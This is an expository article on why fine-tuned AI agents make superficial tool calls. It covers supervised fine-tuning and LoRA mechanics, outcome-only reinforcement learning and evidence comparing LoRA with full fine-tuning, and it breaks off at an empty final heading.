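# Superficial tool calling in fine-tuned AI agents

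## Tool calls, fine-tuning and what would make a call superficial

Tool calling connects a language model to other software. The model writes a short structured request, such as a search query or a few lines of code. A separate program carries out the request, and the model continues with the result added to its text. An agent is a language model that repeats this process in a loop. Developers often fine-tune models for tool calling by training them further on examples or tasks that involve tools. A fine-tuned model can still make superficial calls, which are correctly formed but contribute nothing to the task.

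*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-reading agent that is asked what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The agent writes a Python snippet, runs it in a code interpreter and then answers. The snippet only reloads and displays the photograph, with no cropping, zooming or other processing, so the agent gets back the picture it already had. Another model, given the same photograph but no tools, reasons only in text and answers correctly on the first try.

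One photograph is weak evidence, but it raises the question of whether fine-tuned models learn the reasoning that tools are meant to support or only the form of a tool call. It also raises the question of whether frequent calling can hide weak reasoning on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Much of the strongest causal evidence comes from image-reading agents whose training included reinforcement learning, so applying it to text agents tuned with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, requires caution.

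### The agent loop

A language model only outputs text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software around the model does everything beyond producing the text.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, divides the process into five steps and illustrates them with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question together with a description of each available tool. For a weather tool the description has a name, `get_weather`, a sentence on its purpose, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool takes. In place of an ordinary reply, the model returns a call:

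`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}`

The application reads the call and runs the matching code, which might query a weather service. It then sends the output, such as `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`, back to the model along with everything that came before. The model either answers that it is 25 degrees in Paris or writes another call, and the cycle repeats. In Anthropic's version, the application continues as long as the model's replies contain calls.

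Software can check the form of a tool call by confirming that the name matches a tool on the list and the arguments fit the schema. This check does not show whether the call was needed, for example whether anyone had a use for the temperature in Paris.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) represents it as a series of triples (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂) and so on, where r is the model's reasoning text, a is the tool call and o is the observation, or what the call returned. The reasoning before a call is known as pre-call reasoning. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how agents keep or lose their calling habits in training, measures it in tokens. The model writes only r and a. Tools are valuable because the observation comes from outside the model. A search result, for example, can contain a fact that the model could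 not have produced.

### How models learn to call tools

Developers deliberately train models to call tools. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own tool formats for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, and reports that it optimized its model Claude on thousands of successful trajectories in those formats. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with custom tools that do the same thing.

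What training changes is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes them by imitation. Each training example pairs a context x with a target text y, and training adjusts the weights to raise the sum, over every token yₜ in the target, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For an agent, the target can be the reasoning, calls and final answer of a trajectory that somebody thought worth copying. The bracket that opens a call, the name of the tool and the name of the city all enter the sum as tokens to reproduce, and no term in it depends on whether the call helped.

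Full fine-tuning applies this to all of the model's weights. That is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took as their example GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, for which every newly tuned version would mean storing another 175 billion numbers. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes it and replaces it in use by

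W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. B starts out as all zeros, so at first BA is zero as well and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then moves only the numbers in A and B, which together form what practitioners call an adapter.

A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning would train all of them. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or one trained number for every 128 in the original matrix. The product BA is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so any of the 16.8 million entries can change, but not independently of the others, because A reduces each input to 16 numbers and B computes the whole correction from those.

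The savings over a whole model are large. Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only some of the matrices. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, contains 3 million numbers.

LoRA determines which numbers can change during training, but not which training method changes them. Thinking Machines trained adapters with both SFT and the other main method, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying text. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes those with high scores more likely. Very often the score is an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and ignores the steps that led to it.

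A widely used version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question (64 of them in that work), and each attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the score

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose an agent tries a question four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right attempts score +1 and the wrong ones −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only the comparison with other attempts at the same prompt matters. Under an outcome-only reward, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score, including the tokens of any pointless tool call.

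There is some direct evidence that reasoning and tool calling are separable skills. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained text agents with RL and compared the weight updates computed from reasoning tokens with those computed from tool-call tokens. On a question-answering task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the two update directions were nearly at right angles, so training could improve one skill and do little for the other. This removes one reason for assuming that a model that calls tools well must also reason well, though it does not establish that the resulting calls are superficial.

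### Need, use and choice

Whether a well-formed call is superficial depends on three separate questions: whether the agent needed to make the call, whether it used the result, and whether it chose the tool, arguments and stopping point sensibly.

Whether a tool is needed depends on the model as well as the task, though developers' advice often considers only the task. Anthropic's guide advises against tools for summarization, translation and general-knowledge questions because the model can answer these from its training alone. This is fine as a rule of thumb, but a large model may easily do a long multiplication that a small one gets wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define need separately for each model. They gave four open models arithmetic and factual questions, ran every question ten times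 without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. By this strict standard, a model that gets a sum right nine times in ten still needs a calculator. A laxer threshold would reclassify some necessary calls as unnecessary without any change in the agent's behaviour.

A single task can also include both necessary and unnecessary calls. An agent that cannot answer without searching may make six searches, five of which add nothing. *AdaVDR* (2026), which studies agents that research questions about videos, applies the test to each call. It counts a call as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the same model cannot recover when it has to skip the call.

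A needless call can be a sensible precaution, like checking a sum one would have got right anyway. But *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which compares models' performance with no tool and with a tool on every question, finds that calls can lower performance where the model already does well alone.

A result counts as used if its content changes the model's answer or its confidence in that answer. A call can also affect the answer without its result being used, because writing the request puts extra text in front of the model, and that text alone may alter what the model writes next. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), which studies agents that crop and enlarge parts of an image, draws a causal chain from the tool action to the returned image to the answer, then isolates the part of the effect that runs through the image. The underlying test is to keep the call the same and change what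 the tool returns. If neither the answer nor the confidence in it changes, whatever the tool returns, the agent was not using the result.

The choice of tool, arguments and stopping point is harder to assess, because doing so requires a view of what a competent worker would have done at that moment. Yang and colleagues, who studied coding agents on bug-fixing tasks, describe agents that repeat a failed call without addressing the cause given in the error message, or persist with a strategy that has stopped working. One of their agents issued the same search command three steps in a row, and ran the tests only after monitoring software inserted a reminder. Each search was valid on its own, so the fault is visible only when the calls are considered together.

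An agent's tool use can be sound in one respect and faulty in another, as three invented examples show. The first agent can multiply 17 by 24 correctly every time without help, but it calls a calculator anyway, receives 408 and answers 408. It would have answered 418 if the calculator had returned that, so the result determined the answer even though the agent didn't need the call. The second agent has to give a village's population in the latest census and can't do so unaided. It searches for the right table and gets the figure 2,310, but answers 2,100, an older number from its training data. The call was necessary and well chosen, but the agent didn't use the result. The third agent has to find out when a museum closes on Fridays. Its first search returns the museum's own page with the opening hours, but it runs the identical search four more times before giving the correct hour. It needed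 the first search and used what it found, but the other four were unnecessary.

The glove call was a poor choice because the code only displayed its input, and the reloaded photograph gave the agent nothing new to use. The example is weaker evidence than it seems that the call was unneeded, because the model that answered without tools was a different one. Need depends on what the same agent can do without tools, which Guo and colleagues test separately over whole benchmarks.

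Counting calls does not answer any of the three questions. The call rate, the average number of calls per task, would be one for both the calculator agent and the census agent, although they fail in opposite ways. It would be highest for the museum agent because of its four wasted searches. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because an agent may have dropped either needless calls or calls it depended on.

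A rise in both calls and success is also weak evidence that the calls caused the success. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used SFT with LoRA to train a text agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that repairs software and can issue a command to consult a stronger model. After training, the share of attempts with at least one consultation rose from 4.8% to 7.4%, and the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, rose from 24.6% to 37.6%. But the trained agent solved 36.2% without access to the stronger model, so access added only 1.4 points, compared with a total rise of 13. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the training as a whole. The agent could edit files and run tests in both conditions, so the comparison tests only the consultation tool.

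Researchers can get better evidence by withholding the tools, altering what they return, or training otherwise similar models on different examples and rewards. They can also train probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to look for signs that a call is needed. They can review whole trajectories to judge the choice and order of the calls.

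## What the training signal can and cannot teach

Training teaches a model only what the training signal distinguishes, and neither the SFT loss nor an outcome-only reward measures whether a tool call helped. This is a reason to expect superficial calls, but how strong a reason depends on the tasks and the examples.

### Imitating a tool call

SFT for agents usually leaves tool results, which the model never has to write, out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on 30,395 trajectories. They kept the tool results in the text that the model reads but excluded them from the loss. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTune*, a software library for training agents, write the loss as

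L(θ) = − Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights in training, q is the user's query and the sum runs over the tokens that the agent itself wrote. The factor wᵢ is 1 for reasoning and final answers and 2 for tool calls, because Lyngkhoi and colleagues regard a malformed call as a worse failure than imprecise prose. The doubling covers the whole call, so a closing bracket counts as much as the choice of tool.

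Suppose that a training example contains this invented call:

`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Harwick bridge"}}`

A search call might be 20 tokens long. The model makes a decision at four of them: the opening brace, which commits it to a call instead of an answer; the tool name `search`; and the two words of the query. The schema fixes the other 16. If the untrained model gives every token a probability of 0.5, each token has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69, and the whole call has a loss of 13.9. After some training, the model might give each schema token a probability of 0.999 and each decision token still only 0.5. The call's loss would then be 2.8, a fall of 80%. About 98% of the model's calls would be well formed, but it would have only a 1 in 16 chance of matching the training example on all four decisions. Doubling the call's weight in the loss would double both totals, so the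 loss would still fall by 80%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern in *Agent-FLAN* when they fine-tuned Llama 2 models on agent data. The loss on formatted text fell quickly to 0.04, while the loss on content stayed at 0.54. They argued that agent data mixes format with reasoning, and that the model overfits the format before it has learned the reasoning. When they split the loss by skill, following the format was easiest to learn, choosing a function and its arguments was harder, and reasoning was hardest. Halving the reasoning examples in training slightly lowered the score on T-Eval, a tool-use benchmark, from 64.9 to 63.8, while halving the format examples slightly raised it to 65.9.

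Agent training can make a model call tools out of habit, but it does not always do so. In conversations that needed no tool, Llama-2-7B without agent training scored 78.7 for keeping tool-call phrasing out of its replies, while FireAct-7B, an earlier model fine-tuned on agent trajectories, scored 40.4. But another agent-tuned model, AgentLM-7B, scored 80.6, and Agent-FLAN, whose training included examples of when not to call a tool, scored 89.1.

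The worked call also exaggerates the problem in one respect. A token's effect on the model during training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Once the schema tokens reach 0.999, all 16 have a combined effect of 0.016, compared with 2 for the four decision tokens. Nearly all of the remaining training signal therefore comes from the decisions, and SFT can still teach them given enough varied examples. SFT fails to do so when the model can predict the decision tokens without any reasoning. If every training example calls the search tool, a model that always searches gets as low a loss on the opening brace as one that bases the decision on the question.

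The reasoning before a tool call can be formulaic too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, point to stock phrases such as "Based on the user's request" and "By doing so". In their example, the call only repeats a function name already given in the reasoning. To find boilerplate automatically, they paired the inputs in 1% of the data with the wrong outputs and trained a model on the mismatched pairs. They classed any token that became easier to predict as boilerplate, because it evidently did not depend on the input.

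Giving more weight to the remaining tokens during SFT raised the average score on four tool-use benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3 for Llama 3 8B, and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. A cruder version, which used text patterns to identify formatting, scored 44.5 with Llama 3 8B, well below ordinary SFT. Changing the balance between tokens can therefore help, but the method has to identify the right ones. Loss alone is a poor guide. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not separate hard reasoning steps from noise. Some of that noise comes from mistaken calls in the training examples, which standard SFT also trains the model to reproduce. *TL-Training* (2024) excludes these calls from the loss.

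SFT does give some training in using results. If the target answer contains a figure that the model can't produce from memory but the search result contains, the model can lower its loss by copying the figure from the result. SFT gives no such training when the model can already produce the figure from memory. Yuan and colleagues collected trajectories that had all passed an automatic check of the outcome, and SFT on them raised their agent's score on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, from 52.4 to 85.1. On a second benchmark, in tasks that the agent solved only after training, the arguments of its later calls depended more on the outputs of earlier ones than they had before training. Looking only at newly solved tasks favours finding such a change, but the change seems to go beyond the form of the calls.

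### Rewarding the final answer

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book, writes that SFT "teaches form" and that RL with a program as judge "teaches judgment". The program in outcome-only RL judges the answer, however, and not the calls that came before it. Suppose that an agent makes five attempts at a question about a village's population:

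| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches and takes the correct figure from the result | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | Searches, ignores the result and gives the correct figure from memory | 1 | +0.82 |
| C | Gives the correct figure from memory without searching | 1 | +0.82 |
| D | Searches and copies an outdated figure from the result | 0 | −1.22 |
| E | Guesses wrongly without searching | 0 | −1.22 |

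The scores are calculated from a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Attempts A and B receive equal credit, although A used its search result and B did not. Attempt D also used its result but is penalised as heavily as a guess.

Because each score covers the whole attempt, the scores for the three attempts with a search add up to 0.82 + 0.82 − 1.22, or about +0.4, while those for the two attempts without a search add up to about −0.4. Training on this group therefore makes the agent more likely to search. This effect depends on B's search, which contributed nothing, because without B's 0.82 the total for attempts with a search would be −0.4.

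Over many groups, training favors reading the tool's result when that makes the agent more accurate. For example, if the agent is right 90% of the time when it reads the result and 30% of the time when it relies on memory, attempts that read the result will receive far more credit on average. Giving all correct answers equal credit does the most harm when the agent could have answered without the tool, because using and ignoring the result then succeed equally often. When every attempt in a group is right, every score is zero, so training does nothing to remove an unnecessary search. The argument therefore predicts that empty calls will occur mainly on tasks that are easy for the model, and less often where it depends on the tool.

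*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* develops this reasoning into an "RL-trap" hypothesis to explain the empty and badly planned calls that its audit found in open image-reading agents. According to the hypothesis, outcome-only RL strengthens a direct link from the act of calling to the answer, and it tolerates redundant calls because they don't reduce the reward for a right answer. Similar faults appeared in agents with different architectures, training data and tool interfaces, which fits the hypothesis. But the researchers trained no models to test it. They say a proper test would need matched training runs that differ only in the reward, and leave this to future work.

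Some training methods assign credit in more detail. *ResT* (2025) divides each response into format tags, tool names, arguments and reasoning. It emphasises the format tags early in RL, then shifts weight to the arguments and reasoning. This changes how strongly the attempt's score affects training on each token, but an empty call in a correct attempt still gets a positive score.

Yuan and colleagues compared decisions more directly. After SFT, they returned the environment to the same state several times, let the agent try different next steps, and trained it to prefer steps that led to success over steps that led to failure. Training on just 1,150 such pairs raised scores on three benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points. Even this method cannot teach the agent to avoid a needless call if it succeeds both with and without the call, because neither step led to failure.

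### Checking whether a result helped

An early method did compare having a tool's result with not having it. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and measured how well the model then predicted the words that followed. For each call they computed two losses:

L⁺ = the loss on the following text, given the call and its result

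L⁻ = the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller

Toolformer kept a tool call in its training data only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. L⁺ is the model's loss on the text after the call when it sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result. Writing a call can help a model predict the text even if nothing comes back, and this definition of L⁻ removes that benefit from the comparison. The loss covered only the next five tokens, with decreasing weights, so the filter favoured calls placed just before the text they helped predict.

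A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before "6,853 kilometers", scored 2.08. In a sentence about 85 patients who made up 23% of a group, a calculator call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02. The filter also made mistakes. A search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a pop single and scored 0.92, although the text had nothing to do with the song.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text with the surviving calls, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. The model was still learning by imitation, and the choice of examples supplied the information about usefulness. The resulting model was somewhat selective, calling a tool for 40.3% of the items on T-REx, a fact-completion test. It got 44.3% right on the items where it chose not to call, compared with 34.9% over all items when it could not call, so it tended to skip the tool where it needed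 it less. Schick and colleagues then made the model call a tool whenever the token that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. The share of items with a call rose to 98.1% and overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, but the model was no longer selective, so the higher score does not show how well it could judge when it needed a tool.

Toolformer's filter does not transfer easily to current agents. It scored each call separately, so the training data had no examples of one call using another's result, and it ignored the resources each call used. It also needs existing text to predict, which an agent working on a new problem doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues used a check better suited to agents when preparing training data for their code-repair model, which can put questions to a stronger model. They rewrote those questions, replayed the repair from the same point and kept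 a rewritten question only if the repair succeeded. They acknowledge that a successful replay does not show that the model needed to ask. Toolformer's filter addressed this by including the loss without a call in its comparison.

### Whether LoRA itself makes tool use shallow

These arguments apply regardless of how many weights training can change. A separate worry is that a LoRA adapter has enough capacity to learn the format of a tool call but not the judgment behind it.

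One source of this worry is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that such tests mostly reward changes in conversational style and reveal little about reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part and found that it accounts for much of alignment, especially in safety, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial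 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis was defined too imprecisely to settle the dispute.

The hypothesis could be true without tool calls being empty, because a pretrained model might already have the reasoning that good tool use requires. A little training on format could then be enough to bring it out. The hypothesis also concerns fine-tuning in general, so it is not a reason to single out LoRA.

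Small adapters can limit what a model learns, at least in code. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. After SFT on programming questions, the model solved 36% of problems on HumanEval, a Python benchmark, with rank-16 adapters, 42% with rank 64 and 50% with rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. When they instead continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, even rank 256 reached only 22%, compared with 26% for full fine-tuning. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

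In 2025, Thinking Machines tested LoRA on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and reached a more favourable conclusion. On small and medium-sized SFT datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if the adapters covered all layers and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about ten times higher. Low-rank adapters fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. In RL on mathematical problems, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to each attempt supplying only roughly one bit of information, right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yields about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter with 3 million numbers has ample room to store them. At one bit per attempt, an outcome-only reward cannot identify which of several calls in a long attempt mattered.

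These results do not settle the question for tool calling. The SFT comparison measured loss, and the worked call above shows that a model can have a low loss and still make poor decisions. The RL tasks rewarded correct mathematical answers, not good use of tools.

Later work has reopened parts of the debate. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that adapters, especially high-rank ones, use far less than their nominal rank, and that LoRA often trails full fine-tuning on mixed data. Agent trajectories may be such data, since they combine prose, code and structured calls. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, but the preset learning rate lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's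 by only 0.2, so the gap may reflect settings more than adapter size. LoRA may even have an advantage for agents that need to keep their general reasoning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that it usually preserves more of the original model's language ability, even when both methods fit the new task equally well.

Superficial calls could come from the size of the adapter, the training objective or the examples, and each explanation predicts different results. If adapters are too small, a higher rank or full fine-tuning on the same trajectories should make an agent more selective about calling tools. But in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), full fine-tuning improved models' answers without reliably teaching them when to call tools, which suggests that adapter size isn't the whole explanation.

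If the objective causes the empty calls, LoRA and full fine-tuning should produce much the same ones, and changing the reward or the token weights while keeping the model and tasks fixed should reduce them. If the examples cause them, an agent trained with the same loss and adapter should improve once its data includes questions it should answer directly and leaves out calls that did not help. Toolformer's selectivity and Agent-FLAN's score on conversations without tools both suggest that the examples are the cause, though neither project changed the examples alone.

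The two causes can also combine, because more varied examples give a small adapter more to learn. An experiment that changes both the adapter's rank and the training data cannot separate their effects.

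## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

If LoRA's small adapters caused superficial tool calls, models tuned with LoRA should make more of them than models fully fine-tuned on the same examples. Few experiments test this directly. The closest ones grade a model's tool calls, count them, or test its reasoning, and most use text models.

### Grading the calls

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 text models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on three public collections of tool-calling examples (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and on a mixture of the three. Every xLAM example contains a call, and about half contain several at once. In ToolACE, 56% of the training examples need no call, as do 73% in Glaive, which consists mostly of longer conversations. On each of the four sets, they compared SFT using rank-32 LoRA adapters,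 GRPO, and a combination of SFT on half the data and GRPO on the other half.

Their version of GRPO rewards the model for matching reference calls from the dataset, not just for the final outcome. A well-formed output adds 0.2, correct tool names add up to 0.3 and correct arguments add up to 0.5, while each call beyond the number in the reference subtracts 0.1. A model that makes the one right call and a needless one therefore gets 0.9. If the reference has no call, the model gets 1 for making none and 0 for making any. Training thus discourages extra calls directly, but which calls count as extra is determined by the dataset, regardless of what the particular model can do without tools.

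When the test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, LoRA SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two, and the combination in one. When the training and test sets differed, GRPO gave the best result in 29 of 54 settings and LoRA SFT in 19, but GRPO's average margin over LoRA SFT was less than one point.

That average understates GRPO's lead in real transfer, because 18 of the 54 settings used the mixed training set, which contains examples from all three collections. Across the other 36, GRPO led LoRA SFT by an average of 1.4 points and alone had the best score in 25. The average also hides large differences in both directions. After training on Glaive, the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 72.8% on xLAM with GRPO and 43.5% with LoRA SFT, compared with 68.1% before this training. After training on ToolACE, the 4-billion-weight model scored 75.5% on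 xLAM with LoRA SFT and 41.4% with GRPO, compared with 76.6% before.

Both collapses occurred when a model trained on many examples without tool calls was tested on questions that all need one. A model that had learned to refrain from calling tools would do badly on such a test. Laskar and colleagues instead attribute Glaive's poor transfer to its narrow format, in which the model mostly makes a single call. They don't report call rates, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

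At 4 billion weights they also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. The table shows the scores on questions from the same collection as the training examples:

| Collection | Before training | LoRA SFT | Full SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.1% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning on all three, and full fine-tuning left the model worse than before on ToolACE and Glaive. Laskar and colleagues suggest that LoRA does less damage to abilities the model already has, and Biderman and colleagues likewise found that LoRA causes less forgetting. LoRA does not always protect those abilities, since the 1.7-billion-weight model's score fell on xLAM. The comparison with full fine-tuning covers only one model size and one learning rate for each method, so better settings might narrow the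 gap.

All these scores measure exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it reproduces every reference call, including the tool names and arguments, with allowances for details such as capital letters. Suppose the reference for "Will I need an umbrella in Lyon tomorrow?" is a call to a forecast tool with the city "Lyon" and the day "tomorrow". A model that produces this call gets full marks even if its reasoning is confused or missing, while one that reasons well but gives tomorrow's date instead of the word "tomorrow" gets nothing. No tool runs during the test, so the score doesn't measure how the model would use the forecast. LoRA's advantage is therefore in choosing tools and filling in arguments, and it may or may not extend to reasoning.

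Exact match is also hard to interpret as a measure of how well models decide when to call a tool. If the test questions resemble the training examples, and the metric counts a correct decision not to call as a match, a model that never called any tool would score about 73% on Glaive. No trained model scored above 49%. Either the models called tools far too often or the metric does not count those decisions as matches. Laskar and colleagues give no separate scores for questions that need no tool.

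### Counting the calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* provides more direct evidence on call rates. In the paper's larger training experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a text model, on 6,000 examples. They first tested the model on each task without tools. If it succeeded, the training target was its own direct answer. If it failed, the target was a trajectory with a tool call, the result and a final answer.

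They then tested it on 2,250 tasks involving calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure step by step. A third of the tasks were easy enough for most models to do alone, and another third were nearly impossible without a tool. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 0.941 |
| Full SFT, 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.951 |
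| Full SFT, 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 0.998 |
| LoRA SFT, rank 16, 6,000 examples | 89.6% | 0.937 |

Full SFT on 6,000 examples increased the number of tool calls over the whole test by about 128, while LoRA reduced it by about nine. This is evidence against the idea that LoRA in particular makes models call tools more.

The LoRA result does not show that the model learned to avoid unnecessary tool calls. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, and an adapter that had learned almost nothing would have produced similar figures. The LoRA model could also have made fewer calls on easy tasks and more on hard ones, leaving the average unchanged, but the published results for the trained models do not separate the difficulty levels. There was room for fewer calls, since a probe-based method reduced the untrained model's calls to 0.582 per task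 with 88.5% accuracy.

The effect of full SFT also varied between models. Training on 900 examples reduced the number of calls by 18% in Qwen3-1.7B but increased it by 1% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and by 2% in Llama-3.1-8B. A single figure for the effect of fine-tuning on call rate would therefore be of little use, even for one training recipe.

LoRA sharply raised the call rate in one experiment with an image-reading model. In *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2026) used SFT with rank-32 LoRA to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose one of four options for each question: answer directly, search using the picture, search using text, or do both searches. They determined the correct option for each training example by testing what the model could already answer. After they balanced the categories, about 70% of the 98,806 training examples had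 a search as the target.

Before training, when the model was prompted to pick an option, it searched for an average of 9.7% of questions across six test sets. After training, it searched for 75.3%. Many of the extra searches were useful, since the average score rose from 59.9 to 65.3 out of 100. But they did harm on Visual7W, a set of questions about photographs that the model could mostly answer alone. The trained agent searched for 40% of those questions, and its score fell from 75.4 to 71.4.

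These needless searches do not seem to be specific to LoRA. On Life VQA, a set of 149 questions about everyday pictures, the LoRA agent answered 8.1% without searching and the fully fine-tuned agent only 2.7%, a difference of eight questions. Their scores were close, at 71.8 and 72.5. With a very small adapter, at rank 8, the training loss stayed high and the loss on held-out examples rose sharply after 2,500 steps. A rank 32 adapter learned the training examples about as well as full fine-tuning. An adapter can therefore be too small to learn when to search, although a high loss does not by itself imply too many searches.

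### The supply of tool examples

The image-reading agent ended up searching about as often as its training examples did. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the supply of examples, based on Spanish-language cybersecurity models trained from scratch. The models have 42 million and 260 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The test has 200 questions that each require a particular tool, and the score is the share on which the model's first call names the right one.

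After SFT on 62,513 examples of many kinds, both models scored zero. Santillana then trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the smaller model on another 296 examples, mostly tool calls, and the score stayed at zero. With 2,801 tool examples and an adapter of the same rank, the smaller model averaged 14.5% over four runs and the larger one 44.5%. Santillana describes the two training sets as having one tool example in 211 and one in 21, and concludes that the low density of tool examples, rather than model size, had held the models back.

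The model's score of zero reflects how unlikely it was to start a tool call. After training on the 296 examples, it gave the Spanish word "En" a 65% probability of starting a reply, and the token that opens a tool call less than 0.1%. It made no correct and recognisable calls, though some replies contained fragments that looked like calls, with invented arguments and no opening token.

The density explanation for the large jump between the two adapters has several problems. Santillana calculated the ratios by comparing the new tool examples with the 62,513 examples from the earlier SFT, but the adapters trained almost entirely on tool examples, so the ratios do not describe their training data. The number of examples also rose almost tenfold along with the ratio, and either could have caused the jump. The earlier SFT set contained 6,327 tool examples, or about one in ten, which is denser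 than one in 21, yet it produced a score of zero.

It is safer to conclude only that the tool examples had a large effect with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and that the choice between the two methods does not explain this effect. With the LoRA adapter's rank fixed, a model that had made no correct calls made some after training on a larger set of tool examples. The examples also helped with full fine-tuning. Santillana's 42-million-weight model scored 23.0% after SFT of all its weights on the same 2,801 tool examples mixed with about 17,000 others.

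More tool calling did not come with more knowledge. On summaries of software vulnerabilities, the smaller model scored 0.320 out of 1 for including expected keywords after LoRA training on the 296 examples, but only 0.011 after training on the 2,801. Santillana attributes the lower score to the lack of knowledge examples in the larger set. Every question in the tool test required a call, so the test could not detect whether the model had also started calling tools unnecessarily.

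### Copying reasoning or its appearance

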